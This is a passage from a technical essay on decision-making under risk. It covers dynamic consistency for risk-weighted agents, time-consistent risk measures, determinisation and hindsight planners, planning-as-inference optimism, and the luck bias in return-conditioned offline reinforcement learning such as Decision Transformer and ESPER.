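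- reduction, which means that the agent cares only about the overall odds of a plan and not about how they are divided into stages.

Anyone who rejects independence has to give up at least one of these. An agent that applies Buchak's formula afresh at each choice point gives up dynamic consistency.

### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up separability. On his view, an agent that reaches the choice in the common-ratio tree has already borne a 75% chance of getting nothing, and that risk still counts even though it is over. The agent therefore continues to compare a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000, and gambles as planned.

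Machina illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. After the toss, the losing child reminds her of this preference and asks for another toss. She refuses, because that child has already had a fair chance. Her refusal is reasonable, and it depends on an outcome that was possible before the toss but no longer is.

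It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to money. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, an agent following Machina gambles if its chance of reaching the choice was below about 45%, and takes the 3,000 if it was higher. Two agents with the same options and the same future can therefore choose differently because one was less likely to get there. Some past dangers, such as a difficult birth, also seem irrelevant. But if the agent counts only risks since the present problem began, its choice depends on when it thinks that was.

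The reply is much worse for an agent with a 1% threshold. Once the agent reaches a situation that had less than a 1% chance of arising, it has to ignore any outcome that was possible only there. If it also factored in the probability of every unlikely event that led to its own existence, it would ignore everything.

McClennen's resolute chooser also gambles in the tree, but for a different reason. Machina's agent prefers the gamble at the choice point because of the risk it has borne. A resolute agent may prefer the 3,000 by then and still gamble, because its plan was best in advance. In this example it gives up little by acting against its present preferences, since it scores the gamble at 2,880. Kosonen accepts that people with preferences like these could use resolute choice to avoid exploitation, though she thinks this defence fails for agents that ignore small probabilities. A resolute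 agent that uses a threshold can be committed to a 49% chance of disaster, while Buchak's weights give even a small chance of disaster at least its full probability when r(p) is never above p.

### Paying for a contract, and paying not to know

Philosophers still disagree about how an agent with Buchak's risk attitude should act when its scores change. If it applies the formula anew at each choice and foresees that it will, it will pay to bind itself. In the common-ratio tree, it expects to take the 3,000, and in advance it scores that prospect at 469. A contract that binds it to gamble costs 10 and scores 480 − 10 = 470, so it signs. It ends up with 3,990 or −10, when it could have had 4,000 or 0 by gambling without the contract.

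An agent that doesn't foresee its later choices can lose money by switching plans and then switching back. It first plans to take the 3,000, then pays 5 to switch to the gamble. If it reaches the choice, it pays 100 to switch back. It ends up with 2,895 if it reaches the choice and −5 if it doesn't, instead of 3,000 or 0.

An agent that foresees its own choices may also prefer not to learn something relevant to them. If it has to decide before learning whether it has passed the first stage, it gambles and scores its prospects at 480. If it learns the result first, it will take the 3,000, which it scores at 469 in advance. It will therefore give up as much as 11 units to avoid finding out. An expected-utility agent has no such reason to avoid free information, provided that learning it affects nothing else and the agent can ignore it.

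The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, last revised May 2025) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem well suited to a person's concerns but together serve those concerns badly. Money pumps are extreme cases, but they show a defect in the agent's preferences only if the agent has no reasonable way of choosing that avoids the loss. Machina's agent and McClennen's will both gamble at the choice point even without the contract, so neither pays for it.

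*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that it must be a mistake to accuse the agent of ending up badly by its own standards. If the agent cares about prospects for their own sake, a change in its prospects changes what counts as doing well, so its later choice may serve what it then cares about. If it cares about prospects only because of the outcomes they may lead to, it can avoid the bad sequences of choices without giving up its preferences. This is a good defence of an agent that can keep to a plan, but it doesn't help one that cares only about outcomes and still pays 10 units for a contract it doesn't need.

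Another objection, made by Richard Pettigrew, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek in 2025, is that risk-weighted rules can undermine themselves when an agent uses them to decide which rule to follow. In the common-ratio tree, for example, an agent choosing in advance which rule to apply at the choice point would prefer expected value to its own formula. Expected value favours the gamble there, by 3,200 to 3,000, while the agent's formula favours the sure sum. Resolute choice answers this objection too, since a resolute agent doesn't apply any rule afresh at the choice point.

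In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) says that much of her discussion applies to other views that violate independence. The money pumps carry over, but the drawbacks of escaping them differ. Someone who thinks that risks already borne matter, or that a good plan is a reason to follow it, can keep Buchak's theory. Someone who rejects both ideas has a strong reason to accept expected utility theory, because people who follow it avoid these losses without having to remember past risks or hold to a plan they no longer prefer.

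### When the stages matter

The remaining way to reject independence is to give up reduction. An agent can start at the end of the tree, replace each choice with the score of its best option, and apply its rule again at the stage before. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, it replaces the choice with 3,000 and scores the whole tree at 469. It plans to take the 3,000, and later does so. In Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage experiment, 78% of participants also chose the 3,000.

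The drawback is that dividing a gamble into stages changes its value. The agent values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 480 if it is settled in one stage, but at 450 if it is split into a 25% chance followed by an 80% chance. It would give up as much as 30 units to avoid hearing the result of the first stage, even when it has nothing to decide. The effect grows with the number of stages. The agent values the 1,000-unit prize at 1.2 units as a single 0.24% chance, but at 0.28 if it must win five 30% chances in a row.

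Faria defends giving up reduction in some situations, using a model that David Kreps and Evan Porteus published in 1978. In this model, people may care about when they learn the outcome. They may prefer to learn it later because they value hope, or earlier because they hate suspense. The model keeps dynamic consistency. Faria recommends it where time passes and such feelings matter, and thinks the simpler standard theory may be better elsewhere. This seems right for a patient waiting for test results, but Faria's defense gives a company with no feelings about suspense no reason to value the same odds differently.

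### Averaging the worst outcomes

Investors and engineers often judge a plan by its conditional value at risk, the average of its worst outcomes up to a share α of the total probability. If α is 50%, a single long shot from the three-round example scores 0, because its 10% chance of winning lies outside the worst half. The favourable bet scores 0.4 and keeping the unit scores 1.

This measure has the same conflict between planning and acting. An agent tosses a coin and receives 5 units on heads and nothing on tails. It then chooses between a sure 2 units and an even chance of 8 units or nothing. It has four plans.

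| After heads | After tails | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 | Take 2 | 7; 2 | 2 |
| Take 2 | Gamble | 7; 8 or 0 | 3.5 |
| Gamble | Take 2 | 5 or 13; 2 | 2 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 5 or 13; 8 or 0 | 2.5 |

If the agent scores each plan once, at the start, it chooses to take the 2 units after heads and gamble after tails. But if the coin lands tails and the agent scores its options again, it gets nothing in the worst half of the gamble's outcomes, so the gamble scores 0 and the agent takes the 2 units. By its original standard, this behaviour is worth 2 instead of 3.5, and it would give up as much as 1.5 units in advance to prevent it. The agent has become more cautious than it planned to be because the worst half of what remains after tails is only a quarter of the original possibilities.

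The agent can avoid the reversal by scoring stage by stage. The gamble scores 0 after either result, so the agent takes the 2 units. It then averages the worst half of 7 and 2, which gives 2. Mathematicians call a risk measure time-consistent if a plan that scores at least as well as another after every result also scores at least as well in advance. Scoring stage by stage has this property, but it makes the agent extremely cautious in long games. If ten fair coin tosses each bring a gain or a loss, an agent that averages the worst half at every stage considers only the history in which all ten bring losses, which has a probability of one in 1,024.

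A third method is to add the running total to the agent's description of its situation, along with a target. It relies on the fact that the average of the worst share α equals the highest value, over all targets s, of

s − (1/α) × E[max(s − total, 0)]

The last term contains the average shortfall below the target. In the example, the best target is 7. After heads the agent has 5 units, so taking 2 more leaves no shortfall, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 1. After tails it has nothing, so taking 2 leaves a shortfall of 5, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 3.5. The agent therefore takes the 2 units after heads and gambles after tails, as in the best plan. The plan's average shortfall is 1.75, so the formula gives 7 − 2 × 1.75 = 3.5, which matches the table.

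For a fixed target, the agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function that rises with the total up to 7 and is flat above it. It can work backwards without changing its mind, as long as it remembers its total and keeps the target. If it chose a new target after tails, it would return to taking the 2 units. The target comes from the whole tree as it looked at the start, so possibilities that never happened still influence the agent's choice, as they do on Machina's view.

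The three methods have different effects on an agent that ignores probabilities below 1%. If it scores the game with five chances once, at the start, it ignores the prize but will want to play on after two successes. If it scores stage by stage, it never changes its mind, but it values its place at the full 2.43 units because each 30% chance is above the threshold. Any long shot can therefore pass the threshold if it is divided into steps of at least 1%. A running total doesn't help either, because the agent has received nothing by the time it has to choose. It would have to remember that it had a 9% chance of getting that far, and it would then sell its place for 20 units, as it had planned.

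## Which planners with a known model count on luck?

A planner can have the correct odds of every gamble and still produce plans that depend on luck. Averaging over chance takes a lot of computation, since even thirty gambles with two outcomes each have over a billion combinations of results. A program that plans without chance only has to find one good sequence of actions, which is much faster. Some planners therefore remove chance from the problem before planning, and how they remove it affects which plans they choose.

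### Turning chance into choice

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways of removing chance from a planning problem, called determinisation. All-outcomes determinisation splits each action into several, one for each possible result. An agent in the three-round example then has five options per round instead of three: keep its wealth, win the favourable bet, lose the favourable bet, win the long shot, or lose the long shot. If it wants as much wealth as possible, it will choose to win the long shot three times. This is maximax, and in reality the plan ends with nothing 99.9% of the time.

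Single-outcome determinisation keeps one outcome for each action, such as the most probable one, and deletes the rest. In the example, the agent then treats the favourable bet as a certain win and the long shot as a certain loss, so it makes three favourable bets. That is the best plan here, but the method can easily go wrong with other bets. The agent would stake everything on a bet that returns 1.1 times the stake with probability 60% and nothing otherwise, which loses 34% on average. It would refuse a bet that triples the stake with probability 45%, which gains 35% on average.

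The program FF-Replan uses determinisation to simplify the problem, then passes it to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. It carries out the sequence of actions that FF finds. If something unexpected happens, it runs FF again from the new situation, repeating this until it reaches the goal.

With all-outcomes determinisation, FF-Replan takes an action only if it begins some sequence that could reach the goal, but it ignores that sequence's probability. Suppose the agent in the three-round example needs at least 5 units. Winning one long shot is enough, while the favourable bet has to win three times. A planner that prefers short sequences will take the long shot and succeed 10% of the time, although three favourable bets would succeed 21.6% of the time.

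### Why FF-Replan won in 2004

Despite these weaknesses, FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004. Ten planners took part and had up to 30 attempts at each problem. The winning version kept only the most probable outcomes. Yoon and his co-authors later tested the all-outcomes version on the same problems.

Of the 20 problems in their results, 14 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. An action might drop a block on the table or send a truck to the wrong city, but the planner could always recover and try again. The all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30 attempts at each of these problems, and the winning version did the same on 12 of the 14. Counting on luck does little harm under these conditions. If an action works one time in ten and failure does no damage, a planner that assumes it will work needs ten tries on average.

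*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) attributes the win mainly to the choice of problems. A disproportionate number were ordinary planning problems with some noise added. The organisers had also included problems designed to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty. The table below shows the successes in 30 attempts on five of the other problems.

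| Problem | FF-Replan, most probable outcomes | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, with actions that rarely take effect | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, with roadside help for flat tyres | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without roadside help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoi, with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In the travel problem, the most probable result of trying to complete an action is that nothing happens. The winning version deleted the rare successes, so it found no way to reach the goal. The all-outcomes version kept trying until it succeeded.

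The last three problems contain dead ends, from which the planner can't recover. In the driving problem without roadside help, one of two routes has spare tyres at some locations and the other has none. If the route without spares has five stages, each with a 10% risk of a flat tyre, a driver who takes it will arrive only 59% of the time. Single-outcome determinisation deletes the flat tyres, and all-outcomes determinisation lets the planner choose not to have one, so neither gives the planner a reason to take the route with spares. In the exploding-blocks problem, putting down a block can destroy whatever is underneath it. The safe method is to set off the explosion over a block that the planner doesn't need, but a planner that can choose its outcomes has no reason to do this.

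FF-Replan didn't enter the 2006 competition. In later tests, its all-outcomes version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine groups of problems. Yoon and colleagues explain that some of the dangerous problems were easier than in 2004. On the driving problems that did require a careful choice of route, their planner seems to have avoided flat tyres by luck. Its successful runs could also be very long. In a ball-catching task, they averaged 588 actions, compared with 20 for the official winner, though the winner succeeded less than half as often.

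These results led some people to suggest that replanning might be enough for planning under uncertainty in general. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded by identifying a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems on which replanning can do badly, and later competitions included more problems of this kind. FF-Replan's success is good evidence that a planner can ignore the odds when failures do little harm and can be undone, but it doesn't show much about problems in which one failure is final, as it is for an agent that stakes everything it has.

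### Hindsight optimisation

Hindsight optimisation keeps the speed of planning without chance, but the planner can't choose how chance events turn out. It draws a random future that fixes the outcome of every action at each step, then looks for the best plan in that future. It repeats this for many futures and compares the available actions by their average results. In the three-round example, the long shot wins in only about 10% of the sampled futures, so the planner no longer treats it as a sure win.

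Within each sampled future, though, the planner knows everything that will happen. An agent with such foreknowledge multiplies its wealth by 1.94 per round on average, as we saw earlier. With two rounds left after the first choice, hindsight optimisation therefore scores the three options as follows:

- keep: 1 × 1.94² = 3.76
- favourable bet: 1.2 × 1.94² = 4.52
- long shot: 0.5 × 1.94² = 1.88

The planner correctly chooses the favourable bet, although it scores that bet at 4.52 and the agent can achieve only 1.728 on average. The ranking is right because foreknowledge inflates all three scores by the same factor.

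Yoon and his co-authors suggested a variant that records the first action of the best plan in each sampled future and picks the most frequent one. It also chooses the favourable bet here, because that is the best first action in 54% of futures. But counting futures ignores how much the agent gains in each. If we replace the favourable bet with the one that triples the stake with probability 45%, betting is best in 40.5% of futures and keeping in 49.5%, so the planner keeps its wealth. It would take the bet if it averaged the scores instead.

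Foreknowledge can also inflate some options more than others. Suppose an agent can either take a sure 6 units or enter a guessing game, in which it calls heads or tails before a fair coin toss and wins 10 units if it is right. The game is worth 5 on average. But the planner chooses its call separately for each sampled future, with the result of the toss already fixed, so it always calls correctly, scores the game at 10 and enters. When it has to make the call, it scores heads and tails at 5 each, because each is right in half of the futures.

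The agent's estimate has halved although it has learned nothing. If it can now pay 1 unit to return to the start, it will, because it expects to enter again, call correctly and end up with 9. It will keep paying as long as there is time for another game. The agent's values don't change and it knows the odds, but it plans with information it won't have when it acts.

Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, report that this approach beat FF-Replan and several other planners on many problems. They also give conditions that guarantee it is effective at reaching goals, and examples where it fails. Its main practical drawback is that the planner has to solve many problems before each action, which takes a very large amount of computation, according to Yoon, Ruml and colleagues in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic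 Planning*.

Policy rollout is a simpler alternative that needs no foreknowledge. The agent simulates each available action with the real odds, lets an existing planner such as FF-Replan make all later choices in the simulation, and averages the results. Suppose the existing planner always takes the long shot. In the first round of our example, keeping then scores 1 × 0.5² = 0.25, the favourable bet 0.30 and the long shot 0.125, so the agent makes the favourable bet. If it repeats the calculation in each round, it makes three favourable bets, even though the existing planner would have made none. Yoon and his colleagues tried a prototype on the exploding-blocks problems of 2006 and found a significant improvement over FF-Replan.

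### Planning as inference

A planner can use the correct odds and still count on luck. This can happen if it treats planning as inference, assuming that things went well and working out what the agent probably did.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the method. For each step, the model includes a yes-or-no variable that stands for "this step was optimal". The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the step's reward. (If necessary, we can subtract a constant from all rewards so that none of these probabilities is above 1.) The planner then conditions on "yes" at every step, which gives each history a probability proportional to

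P(history) × exp(total value / T)

Here T is a positive number called the temperature, which Levine's basic formula sets to 1. The lower T is, the more strongly the planner favours histories with high total value.

Conditioning on success works well if nothing is left to chance. When all sequences of actions are equally probable beforehand, the history with the highest total value becomes the most probable, and the agent can copy its actions. But if chance affects the outcome, P(history) includes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the chance outcomes, and conditioning on success changes both. Similarly, if we know that an agent ended the three-round example with 125 units, we know it won its first long shot.

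Suppose an agent can have a sure 1 unit or a 20% chance of 3 units, is equally likely beforehand to choose either, and T is 1. The two options have the following weights:

- gamble: 0.2 × e³ + 0.8 × e⁰ = 4.82
- sure 1: e¹ = 2.72

The gamble gets 64% of the total weight, although its average value is only 0.6. Most of that weight comes from the history in which the agent wins, so conditioning on success and on the agent having gambled raises the probability of winning from 20% to 83%.

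In general, this method scores a gamble X at

T × ln E[exp(X / T)]

which is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility with β = −1/T, a risk-seeking agent. The gamble in the example scores 1.57 and beats the sure 1. Levine describes such scores as optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate them even if much worse outcomes are more likely. The score depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Score of a 20% chance of 3 |
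|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 2.84 |

As the temperature falls, the gamble's score rises from near its average of 0.6 toward the prize of 3, which is its score under maximax. The gamble beats the sure 1 at any temperature below about 2.24. Awkwardly, the temperature also controls how consistently the agent picks the highest-scoring option, so the agent chooses almost at random at a high temperature and almost always takes the gamble at a low one.

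The probability of a prize has surprisingly little effect on the score. If a prize is large compared with the temperature T, a probability of p lowers its score by about T × ln(1/p). At T = 1, a one-in-a-million chance of 20 units scores 6.2, only 13.8 less than a guaranteed 20 units. In the three-round example, the plan to take three long shots scores 117, although its expected total value is −0.875.

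Evaluating from the decision time onward doesn't help, because exponential utility ignores value already realised.

### Holding the odds fixed

We can correct the method by letting the planner change the agent's choices but not the odds. To see how this works, we can describe inference as a search for the best probability distribution over histories. Let P be the distribution before conditioning and q any other distribution. The planner looks for the q that maximises

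E_q[total value] − T × E_q[ln(q(history) / P(history))]

where E_q is the average under q. The second term is a penalty for departing from P. If q can be any distribution, the best one is exactly the distribution that conditioning on success produces.

For the 20% chance of 3 units, this q raises the probability of a win to 83%. The average prize is then 2.50 and the penalty is 0.93, so the score is 1.57. In effect, the planner assumes that it can improve its odds by accepting a penalty, and that reaching 83% is worth it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise attributes the error to the agent's implicit assumption that it can influence chance events, and calls the resulting optimism an artifact of the method.

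The solution is to consider only distributions that keep the true odds. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) sets this out by writing q as the product of the true probabilities of chance events and the agent's own probabilities for its actions, of which only the latter can vary. The true probabilities then appear in both q(history) and P(history) and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

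E[total value] − T × E[Σ ln(π(action) / π₀(action))]

Here π is the agent's probability for each action, π₀ is that probability before conditioning, and the sum is over the steps of the history. The first term is ordinary expected total value. The penalty now applies only to how far the agent's action probabilities depart from π₀.

In the example, the gamble scores 0.6 and the sure option 1. At T = 1, the agent gambles with probability e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e¹) = 40%. Lowering the temperature now makes it gamble less often, with a probability below 2% at T = 0.1. The agent still gives up some expected value to avoid changing its habits, but this loss disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

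Someone who really is risk-seeking might prefer the uncorrected method, but would still have little reason to let one number set both their attitude to risk and the randomness of their choices.

### ThermodynamicBot

The same problem appears in ThermodynamicBot, a hypothetical agent from an online discussion about how AI systems might plan. It has a detailed model of the world and plans by sampling histories from it. The written formula gives a history h with utility U(h) the probability

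exp(U(h) / T) / Σ exp(U(h′) / T)

where the sum is over all possible histories h′. This formula omits P(history), so it doesn't matter how likely each history is. For the choice between a sure 1 and a 20% chance of 3, the weights at T = 1 are 20.1 for winning, 1 for losing and 2.7 for the sure option. The gamble gets 89% of the weight, and it would get just as much if the chance of winning were one in a million.

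The formula also makes the choice depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose an option always yields 0 but can do so in ten distinguishable ways. Each way counts as a separate history with a weight of 1, so the option has a total weight of 10, compared with 2.7 for the sure 1 unit. The agent would choose the worthless option 79% of the time.

The designer may not have intended this. One version of ThermodynamicBot represents the world as a factor graph, a network of small functions whose product gives the probability of a whole history h. It then adds factors for exp(U(h)/T), so the full product is P(h) × exp(U(h)/T), which appears to restore the missing probabilities. The gamble's share then falls to 64%, as in planning by inference. The agent still overrates its chances of winning, because nothing holds the odds fixed.

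The gamble's true chance of winning is 20%, whichever method the agent uses. The table below compares the methods, with random choice as a baseline.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of gambling at T = 1 | Average payoff at T = 1 | Chance of gambling at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that omit probability | 89% | 0.65 | Almost 100% |
| Weights that include probability | 64% | 0.74 | Almost 100% |
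| Odds held fixed | 40% | 0.84 | 2% |
| Random choice | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |

At T = 1, the agent would do better tossing a coin than using either of the first two methods. Critics of the design worry that a search for histories with high utility will find errors in the utility function. The bias towards luck is a separate problem that would remain even if the utility function were perfect.

### Optimism that experience can correct

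Optimism can be useful when an agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent with a finite list of possible environments that includes the real one. The agent assumes it is in the environment where it could achieve the most, and follows the best plan for that environment. When it observes something that contradicts this assumption, it removes that environment from the list and chooses again.

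Suppose one lever always pays 0.5, and another pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent tries the second lever. If it pays nothing, the agent has lost 0.5 and uses the first lever from then on. If it pays 1, the agent has found the better lever.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually acts optimally when no chance is involved. The list of possible environments is finite, so the agent can only be wrong a limited number of times. If experience never contradicts its current assumption, it receives all the reward that assumption predicted, which is at least as much as any plan could achieve in the real environment. With ten possible environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and discounting of 10% per step, the agent falls more than 0.1 short of the best achievable value on at most about 460 steps.

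The proof uses the consistency of exponential discounting. An assumption that looks most promising now will still look most promising later, unless something contradicts it, so the agent has no reason to switch back and forth between plans.

When the environments involve chance, a single observation may not rule any of them out. The agent therefore removes an environment once it makes the observed history much less probable than the best alternative does. Suppose the agent gets a new unit in each round and doesn't know whether the long shot wins 10% or 30% of the time. At 30%, the long shot would return 1.5 units on average, more than the favourable bet's 1.2, so the agent tries it. Each loss is 0.7/0.9 times as probable at 30% as at 10%, and these ratios multiply over successive losses. If the agent removes a hypothesis when the product falls below 5%, it will give up on the long shot after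 12 losses in a row.

By contrast, an agent that follows maximax keeps taking the long shot however often it loses. If it already knows the odds, its losses don't contradict anything it believes. Sunehag and Hutter's agent is optimistic only about which environment it is in. Within each environment it averages over chance outcomes, so once it has the odds right, it has no bias towards long shots.

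This kind of optimism can still be dangerous when a mistake is irreversible. In Jackson's drug case, an optimistic Jill would prescribe drug B, hoping it is the cure. If John dies, she learns that B is the poison. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent will eventually do as well as possible from the position it has reached.

Planners can also use optimism to decide which plans to examine more closely. In *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning*, Leurent and Maillard (2019) compared several planners that learn about a task by trying sequences of actions in a simulator. One of them was designed for tasks without chance and treats any reward it observes as reliable. It quickly found the best routes in a test where an agent moved around a grid with empty cells, deadly lava and goal cells worth 1 unit on the first visit.

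In another version of the test, the simulator reported the wrong reward 15% of the time, so an empty cell sometimes gave a reward of 1 and a goal cell sometimes gave none. The planner for tasks without chance settled on inferior routes and stopped improving even with more simulations. Its moves still had predictable effects, but it could treat a lucky reward as a real goal, and a route through five empty cells has a 56% chance of producing at least one such reward.

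The planners designed for random outcomes found better routes by trying the same sequences repeatedly. They rank each sequence by an optimistic estimate of its value, which approaches the observed average as they collect more samples. An empty cell that gave a reward of 1 on the first visit averages about 0.15 over many visits, while a goal cell averages about 0.85.

The amount of optimism also matters. OLOP, an older method, estimates a reward as its observed average plus √(2 ln M / n), where M is the number of sequences the planner will try and n is the number of samples of that reward. If M is 1,000, the added term is 3.7 after one sample and 0.37 after 100. Since no reward can exceed 1, the early estimates are too high to distinguish good sequences from bad ones, and OLOP tries them almost evenly. Leurent and Maillard's version caps each estimate at 1, and it matched OLOP's performance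 with about a tenth as many simulations.

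## What happens when agents learn from their most successful runs?

Leurent and Maillard's planners could test a promising sequence by running it again in the simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has only a fixed record of earlier runs, so it can't test a sequence this way. One simple approach is to copy the runs that went best.

Return-conditioned learning is a version of this approach. A run's return is its total reward, sometimes discounted. A model learns from recorded runs to predict which action the agent took, given the agent's situation and the return it went on to earn. The user then sets a high target return, and the agent takes the action that the model predicts for that target. After each step, the agent subtracts that step's reward from the target and uses the new target to choose its next action.

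Decision Transformer, published in 2021, is the best-known system of this kind. It uses the type of neural network found in large language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a small conventional network does about as well on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks. This suggests that the target return matters more than the type of network.

### Why lucky gambles enter the selected runs

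Let π₀(a) be the probability that the recorded agent took action a in some situation, and let P(z | a) be the probability that a run earns return z after that action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a among the runs that earned z is

P(a | z) = π₀(a) × P(z | a) / P(z)

This depends on how often an action leads to z, but not on what happens the rest of the time. When a gamble fails, the run earns some other return, so it isn't among the runs that earned z.

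Suppose the return in the three-round example is final wealth, and the recorded agent chose each option a third of the time. In a single round, only a winning long shot turns 1 unit into 5, so if the user sets a target of 5, the agent always takes the long shot and ends with 0.5 units on average. Over three rounds, a target of 125 leads the agent to take three long shots, as it would under maximax, although only about one recorded run in 27,000 would have reached 125.

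Luck can mislead the agent even when the target is modest. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded agent tried equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 6 on average otherwise, so its overall average is −2.5. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third won the gamble. An agent with a target of 1 copies these proportions and earns

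⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could have had 1 for certain. More data wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions. The fault lies in using them to choose an action.

### Which goals an agent can reliably reach

Paster and colleagues prove when this method is sure to reach its goal. A goal can be any feature of a run, such as its return or where it ends. They assume unlimited data and a model that learns the record perfectly. The agent then reaches goal z every time if and only if, at each step,

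P(next situation | history so far) = P(next situation | history so far, run reaches z)

Both sides are probabilities in the record. Learning that a run reached the goal must therefore reveal nothing about how chance events turned out.

If the two sides are equal, the agent's runs follow the same distribution as the successful runs in the record. Its actions match because it copies them, and the chance events match by assumption. All those recorded runs reached the goal, so the agent's runs will too. Conversely, if the agent always reaches the goal, selecting its successful runs excludes none of them, so the selection can't distort the odds.

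In the gambling task, a return of 1 fails this test because the gamble yields 1 half the time in the whole record, but every time in the runs that earned 1.

An early version of the proof used only the latest situation and action. Mengjiao Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires the agent to remember the whole history. Paster and colleagues report that agents without this memory still did well in practice.

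A goal that passes the test may still be bad. "Take the gamble" is entirely within the agent's control, so it can reach that goal every time, but doing so loses 2.5 units on average. The agent also needs to know how good each reachable goal is.

### Grouping runs by what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, provides this information in three steps. It first learns to sort the recorded runs into groups, aiming for groups that help one network predict the agent's actions but don't help another predict what the environment will do next. It then calculates each group's average return. Finally, it trains a return-conditioned agent as before, but labels each run with its group's average return instead of the return the run earned.

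In the gambling task, each ideal group contains the runs that took one particular action. Only the sure payment then has a label of 1, so an agent with a target of 1 always takes it. In one round of our example, the labels would be 1 for keeping, 1.2 for the favourable bet and 0.5 for the long shot, so the best option would now have the highest label.

The table shows each method's best average score on three tasks, where the maximum score is 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a value-based method that estimates the expected return of each action and deliberately gives low estimates where the record offers little evidence.

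| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (disputed below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. About half the recorded games come from a strong player, and the rest come from one that puts every piece in that column. The figure of 0.8 for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text gives its limit as 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. Decision Transformer did worse than CQL if 0.2 is right and better if 0.8 is right, but ESPER comes first in both cases.

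The puzzle game 2048 adds a new tile at random after every move. In a simplified version, the player earns a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them didn't improve Decision Transformer, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its targets.

CQL solves the gambling task because it averages over wins and losses. Value-based methods can also combine good parts of different runs, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says is difficult for methods that imitate runs based on their return. The evidence that ESPER outperforms CQL in the two games is weaker than the evidence that it outperforms Decision Transformer, because Paster and colleagues tuned ESPER for each task but used a library's default implementation of CQL. They warn that ESPER may fail where it can't learn a reasonably good model of the environment.

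### Separating the driver from the traffic

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) give another small example in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*. One action yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other yields 6 or 4. The first averages 0 and the second averages 5. Decision Transformer chooses the first if the user sets the target to the highest recorded return. Trajectory Transformer, a related system, also chooses the first. It predicts actions and their results as a single sequence and searches for the sequence with the highest return, so in effect it chooses the result along with the action, like a planner that uses all-outcomes determinisation.

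Villaflor and colleagues instead train two models, one of how the agent might behave and one of how the world might respond. Each model has up to 16 variants, so their system, SPLT, considers at most 256 combinations. For each behaviour, it finds the response that gives the lowest return. It then picks the behaviour whose lowest return is highest, carries out its first action and plans again. In the small example, the lowest returns are −10 for the first action and 4 for the second, so SPLT takes the second.

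SPLT applies maximin to the responses that are realistic according to its world model. This removes the bias towards luck but still ignores probabilities. If the first action yielded 3 or 100, SPLT would still take the second, because the second yields at least 4.

Villaflor and colleagues show the difference with a simple driving test. A car follows another that brakes hard at the last moment half the time and speeds away the other half. The car behind has no way to predict which will happen. It earns reward for distance, and a crash reduces its reward by 100. They also ran two harder tests in the driving simulator CARLA. In NoCrash, the systems learned from drives in one town and then drove through heavy traffic in another. Leaderboard adds lane changes and motorways, and its score accounts for collisions, other infractions and unfinished routes.

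| System | Simple test: average return | Simple test: success | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Copying all recorded runs | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
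| Implicit Q-Learning (value-based) | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 66.5 |

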